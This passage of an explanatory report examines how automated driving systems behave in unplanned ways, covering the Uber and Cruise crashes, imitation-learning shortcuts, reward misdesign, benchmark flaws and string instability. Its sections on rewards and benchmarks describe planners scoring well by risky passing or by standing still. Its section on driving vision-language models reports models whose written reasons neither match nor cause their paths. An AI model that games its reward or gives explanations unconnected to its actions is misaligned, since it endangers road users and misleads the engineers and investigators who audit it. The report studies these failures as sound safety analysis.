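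In the 2020 study, the group tried to repair the rules automatically. The first system failed four of its nine developer-written tests, and the second failed two of its seven. A program called ARIEL changed thresholds and comparison signs or reordered the rules, and it kept changes that made the failures less severe. In all 20 runs on each system, it found a version that passed every test, after 5 hours on average for one system and 11 for the other. The best of three simpler methods, a random search that made several changes at once, managed this within 16 hours in 12 of 20 runs on the first system and 5 of 20 on the second.

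To fix the ignored speed limit, ARIEL moved sign recognition above cruise control and changed the distance threshold so that the car would slow down before reaching the sign. Engineers who had tried to fix the failures by hand almost always proposed an extra rule. Afterwards they agreed that it was better to change existing rules where possible, because a long list of rules is hard to maintain and adding rules can introduce new faults.

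ARIEL's success means only that a repaired system passed nine or seven tests, and the repair had to preserve only the behaviour those tests covered. If no test included a lead vehicle braking just before a sign, a repair could introduce a failure in that situation without anyone noticing. ARIEL also cannot add missing rules, so it could not fix a failure that requires a new one.

Both experiments are now of historical interest because they depend on separate functions and hand-written arbitration, and an end-to-end network has no ranked rules for an engineer to reorder. The problem partly remains when a separate check, like Waymo's, can reject or change the network's path, because that check also decides between competing commands.

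Some newer work applies search to conflicts between vehicles. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) presents EVITA, a method that generates scenarios where several automated vehicles interact in varied ways, while keeping each scenario as simple as possible. EVITA continues the earlier search-based approach, but it doesn't test whether functions inside one car conflict.

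### Lost information and lost time

Functions can also interfere with each other when only one of them controls the brake. In a classical pipeline, each module passes a summary of its results to the next. The perception module may output a cyclist's position without a confidence level or its output from a moment earlier. Such a summary can be correct and still lack information that the prediction module needs.

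For example, a change in a road user's classification can affect the prediction of her movement. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. After a full second she has moved 1.4 metres, and her direction is obvious. If the software discards her earlier positions whenever it reclassifies her, prediction has to start again from a single point. The software discards them because the old track may have belonged to a different object, and this does little harm as long as the classification stays stable.

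Waiting to confirm a detection can similarly reduce the time left for braking. Sensors produce brief false detections, and a car that brakes hard for each one risks being hit from behind. Developers therefore make the software wait until a detection has lasted for a while. For the car approaching the van at 15 m/s from 30 metres, a 1-second wait doubles the required deceleration from 3.75 to 7.5 m/s², which is near the limit of what a car can achieve on a dry road. On a wet road, the car would probably hit the van.

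At constant speed *v*, a delay *τ* shortens the distance *d* available for braking by *vτ*, so the required deceleration rises from v²/(2d) to v²/(2(d − vτ)). This equals the original value divided by 1 − τ/TTC, where TTC is the time to collision when the delay begins. The same delay therefore matters much more in an emergency than in ordinary traffic. A 1-second delay raises the required deceleration by a third when the time to collision is 4 seconds, doubles it at 2 seconds, and multiplies it by six at 1.2 seconds.

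Delays also add up across modules. Suppose perception, prediction and planning each wait a third of a second for confirmation. Any one of these delays alone would leave 25 metres to the van and require braking at 4.5 m/s², which each team could reasonably accept. Together they total the full second, but because each team has stayed within its own allowance, only someone who adds up the whole chain will see the problem.

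### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test SUV was driving itself on a road with a 45 mph limit when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct what the software did. The table below condenses the NTSB's timeline, with "other" as the label for an unknown object.

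| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
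| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Can no longer steer around her; suppresses braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounds an alert and starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors had detected the woman in plenty of time, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, so while she was in the next lane, it predicted that she would stay out of the SUV's path. The software could have predicted that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified her as a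 pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. The NTSB attributes this misclassification to a design that made no allowance for jaywalkers.

The erased history does not fully explain this crash. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", which gave the software about a second of history to use, but it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. The assumption about where bicycles go seems to have outweighed her actual movement. Keeping the history might not have been enough without changing that assumption too.

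When the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it began a one-second delay to guard against false alarms, which Uber called action suppression. The system withheld braking during that second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, unless the operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it feared extreme manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. Its test record makes that concern understandable. In 25 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed needless braking.

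Removing the one-second delay from action suppression alone would have done little to prevent the death. The software also limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking, and the car had only 1.2 seconds. If a collision could not be avoided within these limits, the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the impact. Without action suppression, the system would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier.

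The SUV could have braked harder on that road. Police put its achievable deceleration there at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when it detected the emergency. Full braking from that moment, allowing a fifth of a second for the brakes to build up force, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 14 mph and given her a much better chance of surviving.

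An earlier prediction would have helped more. Within Uber's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from about 45 mph, so it had to start braking 2.1 seconds before impact. The radar had detected the pedestrian 3.5 seconds before that. If the software had worked out by the time braking had to start that she was crossing, the car could have stopped within those limits.

The first question in the three-question test is whether a component was outside its specification. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. The operator, who also counts as a component, broke her instructions. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. Her inattention helps explain why nobody intervened, and the NTSB criticised Uber's oversight of its operators at length. But the software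 would have made the same predictions with an attentive operator, so the answer for the software's behaviour is no.

The answers to the other two questions differ for different parts of the crash. Uber had specified both the suppressed braking and the refusal to brake hard in an unavoidable collision, and relied on a human to make up for them. But nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that Uber had foreseen the late recognition, in which the software kept changing its label for a person crossing the road. The late recognition also appears to have required an interaction, because unstable labels and erased history each do less harm without the other.

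The late recognition was therefore probably unplanned emergent behaviour, while the response in the last 1.2 seconds was planned. The cause of the late recognition is uncertain because the system tracked the object stably as a bicycle for one second. If a replay that kept the object's history still predicted the wrong path, the assumption about bicycles would be enough to explain the failure, which would then be a functional insufficiency rather than emergent behaviour. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the severity of a collision.

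Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Repetition on that scale did not lead Uber to correct the weakness.

### San Francisco, October 2023

Unlike the car in Tempe, which did too little, a car in San Francisco made a collision worse by what it did afterwards. The car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its conduct and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Koopman (2024) analyses the crash using their findings and notes that Exponent's 86-page part is redacted.

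On 2 October, a human-driven car one lane over and about a car length ahead of the robotaxi struck a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* says Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* says Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted that she would be thrown into its path. The robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her.

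The robotaxi then needed a fallback manoeuvre. Staying where it was would have been right with a person underneath, while pulling over to clear the lane is usually better after a light bump from another car. The choice depended on what the car had hit and where, and the software got this wrong. According to Fox Business, Exponent's analysis found that the system failed to detect where the woman was and misjudged both the car's own position and which part of the car had hit her. The car started to pull over and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

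Accounts differ on whether the car stopped between hitting her and starting the fallback manoeuvre. Fox Business writes that it continued instead of making an emergency stop, while software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report state that it hit her, stopped and then moved off again. Luu's version is probably more accurate, since he worked from the report itself and complains that journalists often had not. This matters for the design because, if the car did stop, it had already reached a safer state and the fallback manoeuvre took it out of that state.

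Before the impact, the car had also been tracking a pedestrian until she disappeared close to its front. A fallback function that used this history could have kept the car still until someone had checked, even if the collision detector misjudged the point of impact. A rule to stay put after every contact would be simpler, but it would leave cars blocking live lanes after minor scrapes, which is the hazard that pulling over is meant to reduce.

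The first question in the test is the hardest to answer for this crash. "Failed to detect" could describe a component that did not meet its specification, or one that met a statistical specification but reached its limits in an extremely unusual collision. If a component did not meet its specification and the dragging would not have happened if it had, the case is a fault. Nobody outside Cruise can rule out a fault without the company's detection requirements.

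Cruise had presumably specified that its cars should pull over after some collisions, but it had surely not accepted a car doing so with a person underneath it.

As for the third, the dragging required both a perception error and a fallback function that moved the car after the collision. If the car had made the same perception error but the fallback had kept it still, it would not have dragged the woman. If the car had perceived the situation correctly, the same fallback function should have made an emergency stop. The case therefore differs from one in which a perception error simply carries through to the planner, such as when a van is mistaken for a sign. Pulling over is also an acceptable response to many minor collisions. If the detection errors were within specification, the dragging was unplanned emergent behaviour.

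Correcting the collision detector would fix the error of 2 October, but the fallback function would still depend on a single judgement about what the car had hit. A safer design would keep the car stationary until there was positive evidence that the space under and around it was clear.

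## Behaviour that comes from training

Somebody wrote the one-second delay into the Uber software in Tempe, so investigators could find it and ask why it was there. A trained planner has no line of code that sets its response to a broken-down van. The response comes from millions or billions of parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's output resembles recorded human driving or earns a high score. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the network's inputs, but not the response itself, and they may first learn of it when a car encounters the van.

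### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning treats each recorded moment of driving as a separate training example. But on the road, a small steering error slightly changes what the car sees a tenth of a second later.

The result is compounding error. Suppose a network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong in scenes like those in its training data. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so if the car always recovers at once, the expected number of wrong decisions is 0.06. But human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to steer back. In the worst case, the first error takes the car into unfamiliar scenes and every later decision is also wrong. The expected number is then about *εT²*/2, where *ε* is the error rate and *T* the number of decisions. That gives 18 wrong decisions in one minute and roughly four times as many in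 two. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that the worst case grows with the square of the drive's length.

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation). The trained network drives, an expert supplies the correct action for each scene the network reaches, and developers retrain the network on the enlarged data. The network thus learns what to do in scenes that its own mistakes lead to.

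A network can also learn the right action from the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can predict braking almost perfectly from the light and ignore the pedestrian. Once the network drives the car, the light comes on only after the network has braked, so it can't prompt the network to brake. In experiments with simulated control tasks and video games, networks that received the previous action as an extra input predicted the expert's actions well but performed worse than networks without it when they had to act.

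In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues (2019) trained networks to imitate recorded driving in the simulator CARLA. Their cars stopped, for example at a red light, and then often failed to set off again. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the recording has ten frames a second, the driver sets off in only one of 300 frames. A network that has learned to stay stationary whenever the car is stationary is right in the other 299 without using the light's colour. The group reduced the problem by also training the network to estimate the car's speed from the images.

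Planners can also learn a shortcut from route information. Many research planners receive a target point, a coordinate some distance ahead on the planned route. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) showed that these planners learn to steer towards this point. This helps a car that has drifted out of its lane to return, but when the point is beyond a bend, the straight line to it can lead across the kerb.

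### What remains in the models of 2025 and 2026

Compounding error is still easy to find. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six released end-to-end models on ordinary turns at junctions. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment. Four of the models had NAVSIM scores, and 86 to 95% of their turn plans passed. When all six models drove in three closed-loop simulators built from real recordings, they completed on average only 36% of the turns, although the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100%.

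The experiments also link failed turns to errors in the car's heading. On one simulator, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts. For most models, 23 to 41% of the turns succeeded from some starts and failed from others, even though the cars had corrected most of the initial difference before the junction. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the entry, in the direction each model was sensitive to, made three models fail 18 to 32% of the turns they otherwise passed. A sideways shift of 5 centimetres made almost no difference. When the researchers instead rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error, about half of the failed turns succeeded.

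DAgger, which trains the model in closed loop, still helps. Gao and colleagues started with a lane-keeping model that passed 19% of the turns on one simulator. Training on recordings raised this to 51%, and closed-loop training raised it to 76%. The model still failed about a quarter of the turns on the simulator where it had trained, and roughly half on the other two.

These failed turns are reasonable candidates for emergence under the three-question test. Each plan can be acceptable on its own, and the car leaves the road only because a small error changes the next scene, which leads to a larger error. Testing plans one at a time will not reveal this feedback loop, just as testing one leader and one follower did not reveal the traffic jam.

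Causal confusion also persists, with the car's own speed as the misleading cue instead of the dashboard light. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, in 24 simulated scenes where a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake to avoid it. In 13 of them, the model slowed by about 2 m/s and hit the car. In a similar test, a stationary vehicle stood 40 metres ahead. Braking at 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would still have been enough at the relevant moments, but most runs ended in a collision.

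A simple classifier could tell from the network's internal visual data, almost without error, whether an obstacle was present. But when the researchers removed inputs one at a time, removing the record of the car's past speed changed the planned forward motion roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The network was also able to brake, since all 24 collision-prone scenes ended without contact when the researchers supplied the obstacle's exact position and pushed the path generator towards stopping.

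In 273 recorded real scenes, the planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the nearest obstacle (0.01). However, most of those obstacles were vehicles parked at the kerb that required no braking, so a good planner would largely ignore them too. The simulated scenes are stronger evidence, because only the obstacle's presence or movement changed between runs.

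It is harder to tell whether cars still stay stopped for the reason Codevilla's group described. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. Two well-known models from 2023, UniAD and VAD, stood still for nearly half the time. Gao and colleagues found that Alpamayo-1.5 stalled in 30% of the turns on one simulator. Neither study traces the stalling to that cause, and a car can get stuck for many other reasons. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) treats "drive by inertia" as a current weakness, but uses the term mainly to mean that planners continue their past motion.

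The target-point shortcut also exists in testing software. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller could replace a model's steering with the angle towards the target point, and in some scenarios did so for more than half of all frames. On a ten-route subset, switching this off cut UniAD's driving score from 53 to 20, while VAD's hardly changed. A dummy that used no sensor data and drove towards the target point at 5 m/s scored 49. Much of UniAD's apparent skill therefore came from the controller, but these tests did not measure how many current models have learned the shortcut themselves.

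### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn a higher score more likely. A simple score for a stretch of driving is

*R* = *P* − *C·K* − *D*

where *P* is progress in metres, *K* is 1 if the car collides and 0 otherwise, *C* is the collision penalty and *D* is a deduction for hard braking and sharp steering. Each term looks sensible. Suppose the car is behind the broken-down van and cannot see far enough past it to be sure that the oncoming lane is clear. With invented numbers for the next 20 seconds and *C* = 1,000, the options look like this:

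| | Progress | Discomfort | Chance of collision | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until the view is clear | 60 | 1 | 0 | 60 − 1 = 59 |
| Pass now | 160 | 5 | 2% | 160 − 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 135 |

Training will favour passing, even though one pass in fifty ends in a crash. The pass gains 96 points before the collision penalty *C*, so it scores higher on average as long as the chance of collision is below 96/*C*. With *C* = 1,000, that limit is 9.6%. The limit follows from three numbers that somebody may have chosen to make training run smoothly, and nobody decided that the car should accept that much risk.

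A higher penalty lowers the risk the car will accept, but not to zero. At *C* = 100,000, the car still passes if the risk is below about one in a thousand. A developer could instead choose *C* so that driving is worthwhile only for a car as safe as a human driver. At one point per metre, driving scores better than staying parked if the car covers more than *C* metres per crash. American drivers cover hundreds of thousands of kilometres between police-reported crashes, so *C* would have to be in the hundreds of millions. At 500 million, the car would not pass the van unless the risk were below about one in five million, and would probably stay where it was. Training would also become difficult, because a single rare crash would outweigh everything else in the score. A reward that distinguishes between victims or degrees of injury raises further problems, which are discussed in the section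 on unavoidable collisions.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), Knox, Allievi and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to published reward functions from research on reinforcement learning for driving. One check tests whether the reward function scores a safe, idle car above one that makes progress and then crashes. Another calculates the crash rate at which driving and not driving have the same expected reward, and compares it with the crash rate of human drivers. The reward functions that could be checked this way favoured driving even at crash rates far higher than a drunk teenage driver's. Nearly every reward function had flaws. The findings show that such flaws are easy to introduce, but they don't show how common they are on the road, because robotaxi companies don't publish their reward functions.

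Benchmarks can introduce similar flaws, because some developers use benchmark-style scores as rewards. Gao and colleagues name AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1 as models trained this way. Bench2Drive's comfort score, for example, would reward a planner for stopping if it were used in training. It rated each second separately, and a stationary car passed every limit on acceleration. As a result, the score correlated almost perfectly with time spent standing still across eight models (correlation 0.97).

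Training can also produce untaught behaviour that developers hoped for. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving network without human driving data. Copies of the network drove a total of 1.6 billion kilometres on shared simulated roads, learning from a reward based on factors such as reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and keeping to the lane. Nobody showed the network how people merge or negotiate for space, but it learned to drive in traffic and beat earlier methods on three benchmarks, including tests among recorded human drivers. In simulation, it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

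The scale probably explains part of this success. Copies that cut in dangerously met other copies that did the same, so the network encountered near-crashes far more often than they would occur in recordings of human driving. The result does not carry over directly to a real car, because the network received the positions of other road users as data instead of having to find them in camera images. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues report a similar, smaller example. The only planner in their comparison trained with reinforcement learning drove the most smoothly for its speed, although its reward had no term for comfort.

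### When the stated reason and the path disagree

Some newer planners build on vision-language models, which are networks trained on images and text together. They write a short explanation, such as "slow down for the pedestrian", and then output a path. If the path followed from the text, an engineer could read why the car did something unexpected. Several 2026 studies tested this, and the results for driving-specific models are mostly discouraging:

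| Model | Path ends on the stated side | All stated actions match the path | Stated actions score better when the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 and 66 of 74 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | – | 39% | 80% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | – | – |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 16% | 46% |
| Alpamayo 2 | – | 14% | 38% |

The first column of results comes from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. For scenes where the text announced a move to the left or right, they checked on which side the path ended. AutoVLA's path usually matched its text (the two figures are for different datasets), while the Alpamayo models did no better than chance. The check is somewhat crude because a small nudge to the left on a road that curves right can end on the right, so some of the mismatches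 may be harmless.

The other two columns come from *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the steering and acceleration stated in the text with those in the path, using rare situations such as road closures, accidents and construction zones. Across ten models, including general-purpose ones, at least one stated action differed from the path in 50 to 97% of scenarios. This measure is strict because one mismatch among four actions counts as disagreement. When actions were counted individually, Alpamayo-1.5's matched 61% of the time.

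AutoVLA does well in one test and badly in the other, partly because a model can turn in the direction its text describes but brake when the text describes a steady speed. Even close agreement between text and path does not prove that the text guides the car. Manalu and colleagues edited the text and compared how far the path moved with how far it moved when they blanked the cameras. For AutoVLA and a similar model, ORION, changing the text's meaning moved the path 3% as far on average as blanking the cameras did, and removing the text or replacing it with filler moved it 16% as far. AutoVLA's text and path probably agree because both come from the same images. Changing the meaning moved Alpamayo-1.5's path more, but still less than a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did.

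Cercola and colleagues placed a stopped vehicle 8 metres ahead of the simulated car. When they turned the stopped vehicle from parallel to broadside, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, yet the planned path became 0.41 metres longer.

Wagner and colleagues are more hopeful. For eight of their ten models, they got better plans by converting the stated actions into a path with a simple model of vehicle motion than by using the network's own path. They argue that explanations are therefore more useful for auditing than people assume.

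Their argument holds if the auditor wants to know whether a model can describe a sensible plan. An investigator who asks why a car hit a barrier needs to know what caused the car to take that path, and the same study suggests that the model's written explanation is often not the cause. Removing the explanations changed planning scores only slightly, and the Alpamayo models still produced largely sensible paths when their explanations were nonsense.

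*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models by asking them which objects in a scene affected the car. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered well did not predict paths more accurately, although 13 models are too few to rule out a modest relationship. None of these studies covers the software in Waymo's or Tesla's robotaxis, which outsiders cannot test in this way.

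### Why critical situations suffer most

Most of the recordings show routine driving. Wagner and colleagues estimate that driving straight and regular turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a popular dataset. Dangerous moments are even rarer because competent drivers avoid them. A driver who sees a broken-down van early also slows down early, so the recording never shows a car approaching it fast. Using a strict filter, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of nuScenes frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed.

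Rare moments also count for little in training. If one frame in 10,000 shows such an approach and training minimises the average distance between the network's path and the human's, improving every ordinary frame by one centimetre reduces the total error as much as removing a 100-metre error from the rare frame. The network can therefore keep reducing its average error for a long time through small improvements in lane keeping.

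Test averages hide the failure in the same way. A planner that failed in 58% of those rare frames and nowhere else would still have a success rate of 99.994%. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's plans entered an obstacle's space in recorded scenes, compared with 58% in simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane.

Benchmarks that combine many abilities into one number make this worse. Gao and colleagues mention two models with the same overall score on one simulator, although one passed 51% of the turns and the other 68%. According to *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026), a blind test policy can even rank highest on NAVSIM under some conditions. The scoring does not penalise certain failures if the reference drive fails too, so the blind policy can avoid a penalty when a simulation fault affects both drives.

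The obvious remedy, collecting more data on rare situations, is slow and doesn't always work. Wagner and colleagues recorded for two years to assemble one thousand unusual scenarios. Gao and colleagues trained their model on examples of recovering from a bad position in a turn. It then recovered from 23 of 27 deviations that the researchers introduced, compared with 14 for a model that had trained equally long without the new data. But it did not complete more turns when it drove by itself, so the extra data had fixed little beyond the kinds of deviation they showed.

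Developers can add alarms for unfamiliar input, which the section on monitoring covers. They can also test the system's response directly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends editing a scene and checking whether the plan changes as it should. Cercola and colleagues ran the same scene with and without an obstacle, and the failure that the averages had hidden became obvious.

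### Waymo's assertive cars

Developers sometimes change a car's driving style on purpose, and outsiders then struggle to tell the intended change from its side effects. The best-known case is Waymo, and much of the later coverage draws on one Wall Street Journal article, *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Its reporter, Katherine Bindley, said in a radio interview carried by WUKY (2025) that the cars used to be "deferential", for example when they reached a four-way stop at the same time as another driver. Passengers and pedestrians now described faster, bolder driving. One man said a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk.

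Waymo confirmed that it had changed the cars deliberately. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Journal that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive". In the part of the article that Human Progress reprints under the same title, he explains that Waymo needed the change to expand in busy San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) adds that, according to Waymo, the cars are still programmed to obey traffic rules.

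A car that hesitates at every junction blocks traffic and invites other drivers to overtake it, so there is a real safety case for some assertiveness. That makes the change to Waymo's cars less surprising than Wilkins suggests in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, where he calls it bizarre for a company with such a good safety record. Shorter hesitation, closer passes around obstacles and quicker overtaking all fit Ludwick's description, so they count as planned behaviour.

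The Journal also documented illegal U-turns and rolling stops, but nobody intended these if Waymo's statement about traffic rules is accurate. They could be side effects of the tuning, or the cars may have done the same things before and people may have started noticing only once the driving style changed. The coverage gives anecdotes, but telling these explanations apart would require a count of rolling stops per thousand stop signs before and after the update.

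The reward example shows how this side effect could arise. Suppose a developer doubles the value of progress because the cars wait too long at four-way stops. The change also affects every other decision in which progress competes with caution. In front of the broken-down van, the advantage of passing at once grows from 96 to 196 points, and the highest acceptable chance of a collision rises from 9.6% to 19.6%. Waymo has not said whether it adjusted a reward, the training data or something else, so this is only a possible mechanism. The company could check by running the old and new software through the same stop-sign scenes in closed-loop simulation.

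Commentators have since linked the tuning to more serious events. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Waymo's driverless freeway operations. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* suggests that the more aggressive driving may have led to rash behaviour. The department itself cited "recurring incursions" into restricted areas. One car had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day another tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. The attempt to overtake could have resulted from excess confidence or from a failure to recognise what the officers were doing. Waymo's earlier recall report on freeway construction zones left a similar question open.

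## Interactions with other road users and across a fleet

A company that makes its cars more assertive also changes what other drivers learn to expect from them. Tests of a single car cannot show this effect, because it depends on people having met many such cars. They also cannot show how a small slowdown grows along a line of cars, or what happens when hundreds of cars running the same software need help on the same evening.

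### Braking that grows along a line of cars

Braking also gets harder from car to car if each driver overreacts by 10%, as in the earlier example where a small dip in speed became a traffic jam. If a driver slows at 2 m/s² to look at the broken-down van, the tenth follower brakes at 5.2 m/s², about 2.6 times as hard, and the seventeenth would need more than 10 m/s², which ordinary tyres cannot deliver. If each car braked 10% more gently than the one in front, the tenth would brake at only 0.7 m/s².

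A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass from car to car towards the back, and unstable if any of them grow. A car is locally stable if it returns to its chosen speed and distance behind a leader moving at a steady speed, but it can still slow down more than the car ahead did.

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen time gap behind the car ahead, is the best-studied case. Engineers often approximate it with the formula

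acceleration = *k*₁(*s* − *η* − *Tv*) + *k*₂(*v*ₗ − *v*)

where *s* is the gap, *η* the gap at standstill, *T* the desired time gap, *v* the car's own speed and *v*ₗ the speed of the car ahead. The constant *k*₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong gap, and *k*₂ how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give a general condition for string stability. For this formula, if the car reacts without delay, it becomes

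*k*₁*T*² + 2*k*₂*T* ≥ 2

A longer time gap therefore helps, and so does a stronger reaction to speed differences.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, measured these constants for seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove set speed patterns, the test car followed with adaptive cruise control on, and GPS receivers recorded both over more than 1,200 miles. The researchers then fitted the formula, with a delay added, to the recordings. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and the longest following distance. With the published constants, the left side of the condition is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car and setting, which is not close to the limit, and the delay reduces stability further.

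The group checked the result for one car model by driving seven identical cars behind a leader at 50 mph, using the shortest following setting. When the leader slowed to 44 mph, each car slowed more than the one ahead, until the last fell below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The drop in speed had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, an average increase of about 23% per car. The fitted model had predicted a drop of only 21 mph, a slight underestimate.

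Those cars are now eight years old, but later tests have mostly given similar results. In their review, Korbmacher and colleagues describe a Swedish track test in which cars from four manufacturers took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond to the car ahead. In another trial, seven cars covered almost 500 km of public road, and lines of more than three or four became unstable enough to risk a collision. They attribute this instability to manufacturers' preference for a smooth, comfortable ride. The formula is consistent with that explanation. To become stable at its shortest setting without a longer gap, the model in the eight-car test would have had to react about three and a half times as strongly to speed differences, which passengers would feel.

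It is less clear whether people do better. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) analysed lines of five and ten cars on a test track and rated 87.5% of its measurements of manual driving as stable. Yet in a 2008 Japanese experiment, 22 people driving around a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

Geffen, Shang and Zhao (2026) suggest in *Safety, Mobility, and Environmental Impacts of Driver-Assistance-Enabled Electric Vehicles* that electric cars might behave differently because they deliver and recover power more smoothly. But the 2015 luxury electric car that Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) tested in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* was also unstable, although moderate-length lines of these cars could still damp some disturbances.

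Automation can also smooth traffic flow. Korbmacher and colleagues cite an experiment in which one specially controlled car among 21 on a circular track largely smoothed out the stop-and-go waves. They also cite reports of smoother traffic from a 2023 road trial with 100 vehicles. Cars that receive the leader's speed by radio can react sooner, but few cars on the road can receive it.

All of these tests concern driver assistance or experimental controllers, so they do not show whether robotaxis are string stable. An operator could measure string stability from its logs by comparing each slowdown of its car with that of the car ahead. String instability has been in the engineering literature for decades, so developers have little excuse for overlooking it.

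### Drivers who learn that the car will yield

People adapt to a cautious car without knowing anything about its software. For example, a driver might be waiting to pull out in front of an approaching car. Pulling out saves 5 seconds if the car yields but causes a near miss if it doesn't, and the driver would wait 60 seconds to avoid a near miss. If the car yields with probability *p*, pulling out is better on average when 5*p* > 60(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed about 92%. This driver would wait if the approaching car had a human driver, since human drivers in this example yield 90% of the time, but would pull out in front of a robotaxi that yields 99% of the time.

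These numbers are invented, but the economist Adam Millard-Ball made the same argument with game theory. According to *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026), he argued that if a car always yields, everyone around it does best by taking the gap, which leads to widespread exploitation.

The same paper reviews field evidence consistent with this. In an experiment by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car and followed it more closely. Wen and colleagues found shorter time headways and more erratic speeds behind automated cars in Waymo's published driving data. According to *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), drivers can also exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them, and aggressive drivers were more inclined to do so.

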